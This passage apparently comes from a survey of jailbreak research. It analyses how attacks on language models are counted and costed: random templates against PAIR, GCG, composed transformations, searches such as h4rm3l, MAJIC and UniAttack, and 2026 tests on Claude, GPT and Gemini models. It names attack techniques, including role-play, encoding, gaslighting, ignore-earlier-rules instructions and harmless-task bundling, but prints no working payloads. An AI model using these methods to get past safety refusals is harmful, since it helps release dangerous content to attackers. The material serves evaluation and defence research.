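Their cheapest attack picks one of eight published disguises at random, such as a role-play framing or an encoding, and applies it to the original request. At the next step it picks again, without using the answer. Their version of PAIR refines a single prompt for up to ten rounds. The attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B, sees only the current prompt, the target's answer and a yes-or-no verdict. The costs per step are

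$$c_{\text{templates}}=2N_ML_{\text{gen}}+2N_JL_J$$

$$c_{\text{PAIR}}=c_{\text{templates}}+2N_AL_A$$

The subscripts *M*, *J* and *A* stand for the target, judge and attacker models, and *L*_gen is the length of the target's answer. A GCG step takes far more compute because it tests 128 candidate strings and calculates a gradient.

For each query budget from one to ten, the researchers plotted the share of requests broken against the average computation used per request. They call this a risk-compute curve. One summary figure is the computation needed to break half the requests.

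The study used ten open models with at most eight billion parameters, 200 HarmBench requests and ten random seeds. One model faced only GCG strings transferred from another model. The table compares random templates with PAIR on the other nine. Computation is in trillions of operations, and a dash means the attack never reached 50%.

| Target model | Templates: computation to 50% | PAIR: computation to 50% | Templates: success after ten queries | PAIR: success after ten queries |
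|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 9.2 | 11.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example answers | 52.4 | – | 50% | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B, then trained on preferences | 40.9 | 79.9 | 67% | 75% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.4 | 33.9 | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 94% | 97% |
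| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | 86% | 98% |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 83% | 75% |

On every model where both attacks reached a 50% success rate, the templates needed less computation to reach it, from 18% less on the first Tulu model to 65% less on the final one. With ten queries each, the templates had the higher success rate on four models, though by only one point on one of them, and PAIR had the higher rate on three.

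The results show that, on small open models, a fixed set of old jailbreak templates applied at random can compete with a refinement attack. The templates used less computation, but they may not have needed fewer queries. PAIR runs its attacker model at every step, so it could reach 50% in fewer queries and still use more computation. The results also don't isolate the effect of feedback, because people wrote the templates and a small model wrote PAIR's prompts.

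The computation figures also look too low for the stated formula. A judge with eight billion parameters needs about 29 trillion operations to read 1,800 tokens, the low end of the lengths given in the paper. But the paper reports 8.2 trillion for the whole template attack to reach 50% on the smallest Qwen model. If the totals leave out the judge, they overstate the relative computation used by PAIR's attacker model. Including the judge would narrow the gap, and could reverse it if the templates needed many more queries.

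Counting only steps understates the differences between GCG and the other attacks. All three attacks broke every request on the first Tulu model within ten steps, but GCG used 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50%. Moving from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest multiplied the computation needed to reach 50% by 20 for GCG, but by only 2.8 for the templates. A larger model may therefore look much safer against an attack that needs a lot of computation, while remaining almost as easy to break with one that needs little.

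The budget can also change which model looks safer. Under PAIR, the Qwen3 model with extra safety training was jailbroken more often than the ordinary version at low budgets and less often at high ones. More computation also doesn't always help. When the researchers optimised GCG strings on a small Qwen model and sent them to a larger one, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%.

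Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic judge makes mistakes and that they may have cut some answers short. Their budget of ten steps is also very small for GCG, which normally runs for 500.

### Sending a successful prompt once more

An attack's success rate depends on whether the prompt it finds has to work again. The Simple Adaptive Attack uses random search to find a suffix for a long handwritten template. Its developers reported success on 100% of requests against several models and released their suffixes for 50 AdvBench requests.

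Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, sent each released suffix to the target once. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests against Vicuna, 88% against Mistral, 36% against Llama-2 and 18% against Llama-3. The rate again depended on the judge, as checking responses against a list of refusal phrases gave 62% on Llama-2 instead of 36%.

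The original 100% and the later 36% could both be right, because they measure different things. A search stops when it finds a success, so the prompt it saves may have worked partly by luck. If a saved prompt works 36% of the time, ten tries will produce at least one success almost 99% of the time; if it works 18% of the time, they will do so about 86% of the time. These calculations assume that every saved prompt is equally reliable. The two tests also used different judges and may have used different settings. Still, the retest suggests that many of the saved prompts were unreliable.

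Sun and colleagues carried out the retest to compare the Simple Adaptive Attack with their own suffix writer, ADV-LLM. With one attempt per request, ADV-LLM succeeded on 54% of AdvBench requests against Llama-2 and 69% against Llama-3. With 50 different suffixes per request, the rates rose to 94% and 98%. They also transferred suffixes developed on Llama-3 to GPT-4, where one attempt succeeded on 10% of requests and 50 attempts on 49%.

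None of those 50 suffixes depended on the target's answers to the others, so the gain came from varied attempts without refinement. But a query budget that starts after training leaves out most of ADV-LLM's search. To train each suffix writer, the researchers searched for suffixes that worked on an open model, trained the writer on the successes, and repeated the cycle five times. This took about 288 hours of processor time on A100 graphics chips. They also trained and tested it on the same 520 requests. On 100 new requests from another benchmark, its single-attempt success rate was 10% against Llama-2 and 24% against Llama-3.

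### How to count the cost of an attempt

Researchers have good reason to count any success within the budget. An attacker needs only one usable answer, which is equally harmful whether it comes on the first attempt or the 90th. A low success rate per attempt therefore offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes trying every known jailbreak on each request as the obvious best strategy, but probably too expensive for an average attacker or for safety testers. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a "work factor" from computer security, where experts ask how much effort a break takes as well as whether it is possible. The cost alone may not deter someone with a single request, since a hundred Best-of-N attempts on GPT-4o cost only about $9. Each query to a hosted model also gives its provider another chance to notice the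 attack.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, try to build this risk of exposure into the success rate. For each request, let *S* be 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, *K* the number of steps after the first, and *N* the most that the attack allows. The score is

$$Z=\max\left\{0,\;S-c\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2\right\}$$

They set *c* to 0.2 and average *Z* over all requests. A success on the first attempt scores 1, a success that uses the whole budget scores 0.8, and a failure scores 0. They recommend reporting this score alongside the ordinary success rate.

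They tested it on 100 JailbreakBench requests, with up to 250 steps for GCG, 20 for PAIR and one for a persuasion attack.

| Target model | GCG: ASR | GCG: discounted | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: discounted | Persuasion: both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54% | 45.3% | 17% | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 39.0% | 31% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53% | 45.1% | 60% | 48.0% | 60.8% |

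All three of PAIR's discounted scores are exactly 80% of its success rate, which under the formula happens only if every success gets the maximum penalty. Menon and Cheng report that PAIR used all 20 iterations in their experiments, although their definition says an attack stops when it succeeds. The discounted score therefore adds no information about when PAIR succeeded. If PAIR had stopped at its first success, a success after four extra steps out of 20 would have lost less than one percentage point.

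The size of the penalty is also a choice, and it can change the ranking. On Mistral, PAIR has a higher success rate than the persuasion attack but falls behind it after the penalty, 24.8% to 25.0%. With *c* at 0.19 instead of 0.2, PAIR would still be ahead.

A larger problem is that the penalty depends on what share of its own step limit an attack uses. A success after 20 extra steps loses 20 points if the limit is 20, 5 points if it is 40, and about a tenth of a point if it is 250, as it is for GCG. An attack's developer could reduce the penalty just by setting a higher limit.

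GCG's steps also don't carry the risk of detection, which the score is supposed to measure. An attacker can run GCG on a downloaded model, unseen by any provider, and send only the finished string to a hosted one. PAIR normally queries the hosted model at every step. A measure of exposure should count only the queries a provider can see, with computation reported separately.

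## Experiments that combine attack methods

An attacker with queries left can add a second method instead of repeating or refining the first. Many attack papers attribute their attacks' success to combining methods, but they usually report only the combinations that worked. Bugnot and colleagues tested every ordered pair of twelve simple methods, so their results also show how often combining fails.

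### Twelve transformations in pairs

In each of the twelve methods, called transformations, a language model rewrites the harmful request in one fixed way. Some transformations change the form of the request by translating it, encoding it or scrambling its characters. Others change its setting or tone with a fictional story, a role for the target to play, or a false claim that the request is acceptable ("gaslighting" in the paper). The 132 ordered pairs of transformations and 520 AdvBench requests give 68,640 combinations for each of three targets: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. An answer counted as a success only if one classifier labelled it unsafe and another labelled it as doing what the original request asked.

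Most of the transformations were weak on their own. Eleven of the twelve averaged success rates of 7% against DeepSeek, 10% against GPT-3.5 and 3% against GPT-4. The other, the fictional story, succeeded on 63%, 70% and 47% of requests, respectively.

A pair had to pass two tests. The survival test checks that both changes are still recognisable in the final prompt, because a pair that loses one of them is really a single transformation. The improvement test checks that the pair succeeds more often than either part alone. If *M*₁ comes first and *M*₂ second, the condition is

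$$\mathrm{ASR}(M_1\text{ then }M_2\mid\text{both survive})>\max\{\mathrm{ASR}(M_1),\,\mathrm{ASR}(M_2)\}$$

Between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs (about 7 to 18) passed both tests, depending on the target model. No pair beat both of its parts on all three models.

These percentages depend partly on a cut-off. Success rates based on very few prompts are unreliable, so the researchers dropped every pair whose changes survived together in fewer prompts than the median, which was 134 of 520 on DeepSeek. This rule removes about half the pairs regardless of how well they work, so 5–14% of all pairs is roughly 10–28% of those tested for improvement. A pair that usually loses one of its changes but works very well when it keeps both would count as a failure.

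The improvement test also has weaknesses. A pair's success rate covers only the requests on which both transformations survived, while the rates for single transformations cover all 520. If the surviving requests are easier than average, the pair looks better than it is. Any increase counts, however small, so some pairs may have passed by luck. A pair exactly as good as the better of its two transformations would pass about half the time, so a pass rate of 10–28% suggests that most pairs did worse than their better transformation.

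### Why most pairs fail

One attack step often erases the other. When the program scrambled a request's characters first, almost none of the final prompts kept both changes. Encoding followed by paraphrasing had a similar problem. Changes in meaning survived more often than changes in form. When gaslighting was combined with another method, both survived in about 420 of 520 prompts on average.

An attack can still fail when both changes survive in the prompt. One group of pairs combined an instruction to ignore earlier rules with scrambling, translation, encoding or paraphrasing. Both changes survived in an average of 338 prompts, but the attacks succeeded only 0.76% of the time.

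Combining a weak method with a strong one can also make the weak one look useful when it isn't. Adding the fictional story after a weaker transformation often raised the success rate well above what the weaker transformation achieved alone, but the pair still did worse than the story alone. The same was generally true when the story came first. A paper that compared such a pair only with its weaker part would report a large gain from combining them, even though the story worked better by itself.

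The results also varied between models. When gaslighting was the first step, adding a second step raised the success rate in seven of eleven cases on GPT-3.5, two on DeepSeek and one on GPT-4. These gains seem to be relative to gaslighting alone. All three models are now well out of date, so the particular pairs matter less than the finding that a pair's success on one model is a poor guide to its success on another.

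The experiment covered only two steps in a fixed order, with no feedback. A real attacker could read the final prompt, notice that the second step had undone the first, and fix it. Bugnot and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on the threat. They report results separately for each pair of steps, so it is unclear how many requests would succeed if an attacker tried several pairs in turn.

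### GCG with PAIR and with WordGame

Stronger methods can interfere with each other in the same way. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues, 2025) combined GCG with two attacks written in ordinary language. In one combination, PAIR's attacker model writes a prompt in each round and GCG adds a short optimised string to it. The other adds a GCG string to WordGame, which hides the harmful words in a guessing game.

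The researchers took their requests from SorryBench, another benchmark of requests that models should refuse. They scored the answers with Llama Guard and with a Mistral model trained to judge SorryBench answers. The table gives success rates on models without added defences, with Llama Guard's figure first.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.0% / 75.8% | 9.4% / 31.4% | 23.0% / 58.4% |
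| GCG with PAIR | 78.0% / 87.4% | 24.0% / 24.2% | 79.0% / 91.6% |
| WordGame | 66.0% / 83.2% | 37.8% / 56.6% | 39.6% / 82.0% |
| GCG with WordGame | 65.7% / 84.0% | 37.4% / 56.8% | 39.1% / 80.4% |

GCG's large apparent benefit to PAIR comes from a comparison that is unfair to PAIR alone. The researchers tested PAIR alone with prompts that another team had generated in advance, while the combined attack could make up to 50 queries per request, in five conversations of ten rounds each. PAIR alone had a 58.4% success rate on Llama-3. If each ready-made prompt counts as one attempt and all requests are equally hard, three independent attempts would succeed on about 93% of requests, slightly more than the combined attack's 91.6%. The paper also gives no result for GCG alone on these requests, so readers can't tell how much each method contributed.

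Llama Guard's figures also favour the combined attack, because that attack's search used Llama Guard to determine when to stop. Under the Mistral judge, the combined attack's gain on Vicuna is 12 points instead of 34, and PAIR alone does better on Llama-2.

GCG and WordGame are each effective separately, but adding GCG to WordGame changed the results by less than two points in all six comparisons. Ahmed and colleagues plausibly attribute this to a conflict in how the target's response should begin. GCG optimises for an agreeable opening, but a target playing WordGame almost always opened by discussing the puzzle. The conflict remained even though the researchers had already removed a part of WordGame that would have changed the opening.

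### Adding harmless tasks

In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, Tian and Tandon (2026) combined each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests with one to five harmless language tasks, such as translation. Another language model then rewrote each bundle as a single query.

Their theory is that harmless tasks dilute the apparent harm. If a safety classifier gives task *i* a probability *ε_i* of being harmful, a bundle of *k* tasks has the average

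$$r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\epsilon_i$$

The harmful requests averaged 0.97 and the harmless tasks 0.006, so *r* is roughly 1/*k*. A filter that scored queries by *r* would accept a large enough bundle even though the harmful request was still in it.

The measured success rate rose with the size of the bundle, but most of the gain came by three tasks. On Qwen3-4B, the rate was 3% for the direct request, 86% when the search included bundles of two tasks, and 96% when it included bundles of up to six. A later version of the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, was harder to break, and its corresponding rates were 0%, 35% and 73%. On both models, each additional task beyond three added at most seven points.

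These rates are cumulative, so they can't fall as bundles get larger. The direct request had one attempt and each bundle size added 20 more, for a total of 21 attempts per request by size two and 101 by size six. Some or all of the later gain could therefore come from extra attempts rather than extra tasks. Running 100 bundles of two tasks each would separate the two effects.

Even the jump at size two may not be due to the added task, because the rewriting model also put the harmful request into a new context. Checking this would require 20 rewrites of each request with no task added. The wording clearly mattered, because when a smaller model wrote queries from the same bundles, the final success rate on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was 57% instead of 73%.

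These results give the theory little support. Most of the successes on Qwen3-4B used one harmless task, when *r* was still about one half. Tian and Tandon calculated that hiding a typical request completely, by their definition, would take about ten tasks, and they tested no more than six.

They also scored how fully each answer carried out the harmful request, from 0 to 1. The average score fell as bundles grew on four of the six models reported, which they interpret as a trade-off between getting past a refusal and getting a useful answer. However, the score is hard to trust. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, direct requests averaged 0.098 even though HarmBench's classifier found no successes among them. Every bundle size averaged less, between 0.063 and 0.072.

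### Unions of variants

An attacker who can't make two methods work in one prompt can still try them separately and succeed if either works. This succeeds at least as often as the better method alone. Most attacks also have many variants, and the published success rate is often only for the best one.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should report three figures for the variants they test: the best variant's success rate, the mean over all variants, and "union coverage", the share of requests that at least one variant broke. They summarise the gap between the best and the mean as

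$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best}-\text{mean}}{\text{best}}$$

The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is 0 if all variants do equally well and close to 1 if the best one does far better than the rest.

Maple and colleagues' main example is PAIR, whose variants are three sets of instructions for the attacker model (role-play, logic and authority). They tested each variant on 100 HarmBench requests, using a single conversation of one, two or three rounds. The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the expected union (the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds) if the variants' successes were statistically independent.

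| Target and rounds | Role-play | Logic | Authority | Union | Union if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, one round | 19% | 17% | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B, three rounds | 53% | 55% | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one round | 28% | 31% | 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three rounds | 61% | 64% | 75% | 93% | 96% |

On Mistral, the best variant broke 69% of requests, and 88% were broken by at least one of the three variants (the union). The researchers conclude that the variants are complementary because they break different requests. But three runs of the same variant would also break different requests, since PAIR's attacker model writes something new each time. After one round each, three independent attempts with the authority variant could break as many as 56% of requests on Mistral, compared with 48% for the union. The true figure would be lower if some requests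 are harder than others, and the researchers didn't run this control. The union is a fair estimate of what an attacker with three times the queries could achieve, but it doesn't show that the gain came from using different variants.

In the same data, three rounds of refinement with the authority variant reached 69% on Mistral, above the 56% limit for three independent first attempts. The other two variants also exceeded their limits, by 6 and 12 points. These results are only suggestive because the test used just 100 requests, and there was no consistent difference on Qwen3-0.6B. The Mistral results contrast with the Google DeepMind experiment, in which repeated first attempts beat refinement. The benefit of feedback probably depends on the attacker model and the target.

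The other example is bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a made-up letter code and then sends the request in that code. Maple and colleagues varied the number of letters the code changes and the number of examples, which gave 36 variants.

| Target | Best variant | Mean | VSM | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
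| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

On Llama 3.1, the 36 variants together broke far more requests than the best one alone, but fewer than the 64% or so expected from independent variants with the same individual rates, so they must have broken many of the same requests. On Mistral, the best variant used a "code" that changes no letters, so its 81% reflects the examples and Mistral's willingness to answer plain requests. Neither the 81% nor the 100% is good evidence that the code itself works.

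VSM depends heavily on which variants a researcher includes. On Llama 3.1, leaving out the 24 of 36 variants that never succeeded would lower VSM from 0.84 to 0.52 without changing the best result or the union. Adding variants can raise union coverage but never lower it. Both figures are useful only with a full list of the variants and the number of queries each one used. Maple and colleagues ask for such a list, which takes little extra work when researchers have already run the variants to pick the best one.

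### Searching for good compositions

Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *h4rm3l*, turned composition into a search problem. They created a small programming language in which every attack is a chain of text transformations, so that a program can write new chains and test them. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The program picks 15 attacks from a pool as examples.
2. A language model uses the examples to write 20 new attacks.
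3. The program tries each new attack on five random AdvBench requests.
4. Attacks that do better than the pool's average join the pool.

The most efficient version chooses examples by drawing a number for each attack from the distribution

$$\mathrm{Beta}(\lambda t s,\;\lambda t(1-s))$$

Here *s* is the attack's measured success rate, *t* is the round and λ is a constant. The distribution always has mean *s* but narrows over the rounds. Early on, an attack with a poor score can still get a high number and be used as an example. Later, the examples are mostly attacks that have already done well.

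Each round uses up to 100 queries to the target. On GPT-4o, the 20 best attacks averaged more than 80% by the tenth round, after at most 1,000 queries. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3 8B took more than 60 rounds to reach the same average.

Those averages are probably too high, because the search picked the best of many attacks after testing each on only five requests. An attack with a true success rate of 60% will succeed on all five about 8% of the time. The researchers therefore retested the ten best attacks for each model on 50 AdvBench requests. The table compares the best result with that of the strongest of the 22 existing attacks that the search used as starting examples.

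| Target model | Best existing attack | Best attack found by search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 82% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 44% |
| Llama-3 70B | 58% | 90% |
| Llama-3 8B | 28% | 74% |

Gains of 32 to 50 points on five of the six models are too large to come only from picking attacks that succeeded by luck. The Claude figures would probably have been higher if Anthropic had not noticed the repeated harmful answers and added filters to the researchers' account. However, GPT-4 judged the answers in both the search and the retest, so the search may have favoured attacks that it wrongly marks as successful. In a check against human labels, 28% of the answers GPT-4 marked as successful were not.

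Across 10,460 of the attacks, success generally rose with the number of transformations in the chain. The search didn't choose chain lengths at random, which weakens the evidence that combining transformations helps. If it produced more of its long chains in later rounds, it would also have had better examples to build on when producing them. The quality of the available transformations clearly mattered. When the search could use only two general-purpose building blocks instead of the full set of ready-made transformations, its 20 best attacks averaged under 70% success even after 80 rounds.

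The attacks worked best on the model they were made for, much as in the experiment with pairs. The ten best attacks against Llama-3 70B did not transfer to Llama-3 8B, but attacks made for any of the six models worked well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

The same approach can improve the search procedure as well as the prompt. In *Claudini* (2026), AI research agents looked for better attack optimisers and mostly recombined known ones.

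### Choosing the next method after a failure

h4rm3l looks for one composition that works on many requests. Qi, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *MAJIC*, instead choose the next method separately for each request, depending on what has just failed. Their attack has five kinds of disguise, including literary forms and hypothetical settings. When a prompt fails, the attacker model rewrites it with another disguise.

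To decide which disguise to try next, the researchers first attacked a model they controlled, Llama-3 8B, with 50 requests. For every pair of disguises *i* and *j*, they measured

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\text{successes of }j\text{ after }i\text{ failed}}{\text{failures of }i}$$

They turned these rates into probabilities that favour the more successful choices:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{e^{A_{ij}/T}}{\sum_k e^{A_{ik}/T}}$$

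A small *T* makes the attack choose the best-scoring disguise nearly every time, while a large *T* makes the choice almost random. During the real attack, the program updates the probabilities as disguises succeed or fail on the target.

Unlike the improvement test for pairs, *A_ij* measures how well a disguise works on requests that resisted the previous one, so a disguise can score well even if its overall success rate is low. The method also mixes composition with union, since each prompt may contain several disguises and a success in any round counts.

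On HarmBench, Qi and colleagues report success on 95.7% of requests against GPT-4o, compared with 84.7% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of six earlier attacks. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 41.2%, while none of the earlier attacks passed 4%. In most cases, the attack used fewer than 15 queries on average, not counting the preparation on Llama-3. The new disguises may explain much of this lead, since the researchers say the disguises outperform most of the earlier attacks even without sequencing.

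### Keeping only the combinations that work

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes UniAttack, a program that does nearly all its searching before the attack. UniAttack reduces existing attacks to short instructions and discards any instruction with less than half the original attack's success rate. A language model then merges several instructions into one template and removes contradictions between them. UniAttack keeps the template only if it outperforms each of its component attacks in a pilot test. If the template still falls short after five rounds of revision, the program starts again with different material.

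On the 520 AdvBench requests, the finished templates averaged a success rate of 87.2% across nine models, one of which had no safety training. Four earlier attacks each averaged between 25% and 53%. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, UniAttack reached 35.6% and PAIR 2.1%. PAIR's figure is probably too low, because the researchers ran it for 20 rounds and scored only its final prompt, whereas a PAIR attack normally counts as successful if any round succeeds.

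Wang and colleagues present the small number of queries as evidence that UniAttack exposes real weaknesses rather than succeeding through trial and error. They report between 1.01 and 2.81 model calls per successful attack. These figures are just 1 divided by the success rate, which was 99% for the protected model that was easiest to attack and 35.6% for the hardest. They exclude all queries used to test and revise the templates. That trial and error happened earlier, and the number of calls per request is small only because an attacker can reuse the finished template.

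### Why searching works better than random pairing

UniAttack's rule for keeping a template is almost the same as the improvement test for pairs. Bugnot and colleagues measured how often an arbitrary pair meets that standard, while Wang and colleagues discarded every combination that didn't. The low pass rate in the first study is therefore compatible with the high success rates in the second.

A search can often succeed even when few pairs of attacks work better than either attack alone. If 5% of pairs do, a random sample of 20 includes at least one of them about 64% of the time. If 14% do, the figure is about 95%. The attacker needs more queries to identify the good pair, but can then use it on many requests.

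Searches also avoid some of the causes of failure. UniAttack rewrites conflicting instructions, MAJIC learns which disguise to try after a particular one fails, and h4rm3l stops building on weak chains. The pairs experiment allowed none of this because it was meant to measure how transformations interact without such adjustments.

Much of the advantage of searching for combinations may still come from using more queries. A fair test would give the best single method as many queries to improve its own wording as the search uses to find combinations. The Best-of-N experiments come closest to this. They compared random changes with and without a fixed prefix at the same number of tries, and adding the prefix clearly helped.

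## Tests of deployed frontier models

The experiments described so far mostly targeted small open models or hosted models that developers have since replaced. In 2026, several groups attacked newer models from the leading developers and found large differences between developers and between successive versions of the same model.

### Four attacks on three Claude models

Researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence attacked three Anthropic models in 2026: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. They used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, about 15 times as many as AdvBench contains, and four kinds of attack:

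- TAP, the tree search with pruning, for up to three rounds
- PAIR, for up to five rounds
- One-shot persuasion, which rewrites the request once to make it sound reasonable
- Fixed disguises from h4rm3l, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces

A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Five frontier models then judged each flagged answer, and the researchers counted it as a success only if at least four judged it harmful.

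| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Average of these two | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.2% or less | 0.2% or less | Not run |

The last row understates how well the disguises worked, because it gives the success rate per attempt while the other rows give it per request. The researchers made about 50,000 attempts with disguises on each of two models, or roughly six per request, and confirmed 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. If every success was on a different request, the disguises worked on 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. Both rates are still far below the tree search's. But these disguises were ready-made, and Doumbouya and colleagues had done much better by searching for good combinations. The new result doesn't show how well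 such a search would work now.

The average success rate of the two main attacks also understates the risk from an attacker who can use both. On Fable 5, the tree search succeeded on 5.0% of requests, and persuasion could add at most 0.4 percentage points. On Fable 5.1, at least one of the two attacks succeeded on between 8.8% and 16.4% of requests, depending on how much their successes overlapped.

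PAIR's results are incomplete. A software fault stopped its run on Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 subcategories, by which point its success rate was 4.70%. It covered 38 subcategories on Opus 4.8, and the researchers abandoned it on Fable 5.1 because of the cost. On cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, PAIR succeeded 18.5% of the time and TAP 11.4%, whereas TAP's developers had reported that TAP did better than PAIR. PAIR's two extra rounds may have helped it.

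The models had different weaknesses. Averaged over tree search and persuasion, attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.24% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.28% on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1. On psychological manipulation, however, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 45.6% of the time. Fable 5 had the highest rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. An attacker who can choose between models may therefore do much better than any single column of the table suggests.

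### What could explain the differences

The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on the threshold of four votes out of five, but Fable 5 is the most resistant under every rule. If one vote were enough, the average success rates would be 10.39% on Opus 4.8, 4.45% on Fable 5 and 9.91% on Fable 5.1. If all five had to agree, they would be 1.37%, 0.82% and 4.11%, respectively.

The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the flagged answers and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. Requiring four votes stops one lenient judge from deciding the result, but it can't remove errors the judges share. The panel also never examined answers the first scoring model had missed.

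Nobody has checked a large sample of the panel's verdicts by hand. In a small sample of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal or an educational framing but then supplied the harmful content, so the panel was right to count them.

The models often returned empty replies. Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the prompts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. When the researchers excluded empty replies, tree search succeeded on 10.13% of prompts for Opus 4.8, 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. They conclude that Fable 5's apparent advantage against tree search comes largely from its empty replies. Success rates for persuasion still differed clearly between models, at 3.07% for Opus 4.8, 0.69% for Fable 5 and 9.50% for Fable 5.1.

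The adjusted rates are useful for guessing what would happen if an attacker found a way to get a reply every time. They are a poor measure of current protection, because an empty reply is as much a failure for the attacker as a written refusal. Each model also replied to a different set of prompts, so the adjusted rates don't compare the models on the same test.

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are also harder to compare because the researchers used different attacker models. They attacked the older two models with one version of Qwen, an open model, and Fable 5.1 with a newer version. Both versions of Qwen had been modified to remove refusals. The choice of attacker model can greatly change how well an attack works, as Sabbaghi and colleagues found with TAP.

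The researchers argue that a stronger attacker should help both attacks about equally, whereas the gap between the two Fable models was much larger for persuasion. They also say the tree-search gap disappears once empty replies are excluded, but their figures still differ by 2.3 points. Their better argument is that tree search's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1, which a stronger attacker shouldn't cause. But they also changed the scoring model for the tree search on Fable 5.1, so this isn't conclusive. The newer model is probably easier to persuade, but the new attacker could account for part of the 18-fold increase. Running that attacker against Fable 5 would show whether it does.

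### Early successes in the tree search

Tree search found 52% of its successes on Fable 5 and 54% on Fable 5.1 in the first step. The researchers conclude that an attacker usually needs a small, well-chosen change of framing rather than a long search, and that extra rounds bring diminishing returns.

The first step of a tree search includes several attempts, though. In the original version of TAP, the attacker model writes four prompts in the first round, up to 16 in the second and up to 40 in the third. If the Italian researchers kept those settings, the first step's success rate of 4.7% on Fable 5.1 means that an average prompt succeeded between 1.2% and 4.7% of the time. The rate would be 1.2% if the four prompts always succeeded on different requests, and 4.7% if they always succeeded on the same ones.

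With those settings, later rounds would also have sent many more prompts for fewer new successes. The requests left after the first round were the harder ones, so feedback may still have helped. The study did not compare later rounds with an equal number of fresh first drafts, as Kramár and colleagues did.

The counts by step don't match the confirmed totals:

| Target model | Successes counted by step | In the first step | Successes confirmed by the panel |
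|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 477 | 247 | 393 |
| Fable 5.1 | 670 | 364 | 685 |

A more lenient judging rule would explain the surplus on Fable 5 but not the shortfall on Fable 5.1. The Fable 5 count may come from an earlier panel of three judges, which the researchers replaced because one member accepted almost everything. The Fable 5.1 count may lack step data for 15 successes. If both explanations are right, the first step's share of confirmed successes was between 41% and 63% on Fable 5 and between 53% and 55% on Fable 5.1. The successes still came early, but it isn't certain that most of those on Fable 5 came in the first step.

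### Longer conversations

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested attacks that stay in one conversation with the target, unlike TAP and PAIR. Working at Cisco, which sells AI security products, they ran 2,006 single prompts on each of 15 closed models and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total.

When attacks used several turns instead of a single prompt, their success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% on Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 34.74 percentage points on Amazon's Nova Lite.

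The fall on Nova Lite gives reason to doubt that the increases measure the effect of extra turns alone. An attacker can stop after the first turn, so with the same requests and opening prompts, the success rate over several turns can't be lower than the rate in one. The two tests must have differed in their requests, prompts or scoring. They are better treated as separate tests of each model, and a model that does well in one may do badly in the other.

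In the multi-turn test, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the attack success rate by 44.83 percentage points under otherwise identical conditions. Anyone publishing a success rate for attacks on a model therefore needs to specify the model's settings as well as its name.

### The cost of a reusable jailbreak

The Italian and Cisco tests count successes on individual requests, but an attacker with many requests might prefer one jailbreak that works on nearly all of them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding one. They tested four companies' flagship models in June and July 2026.

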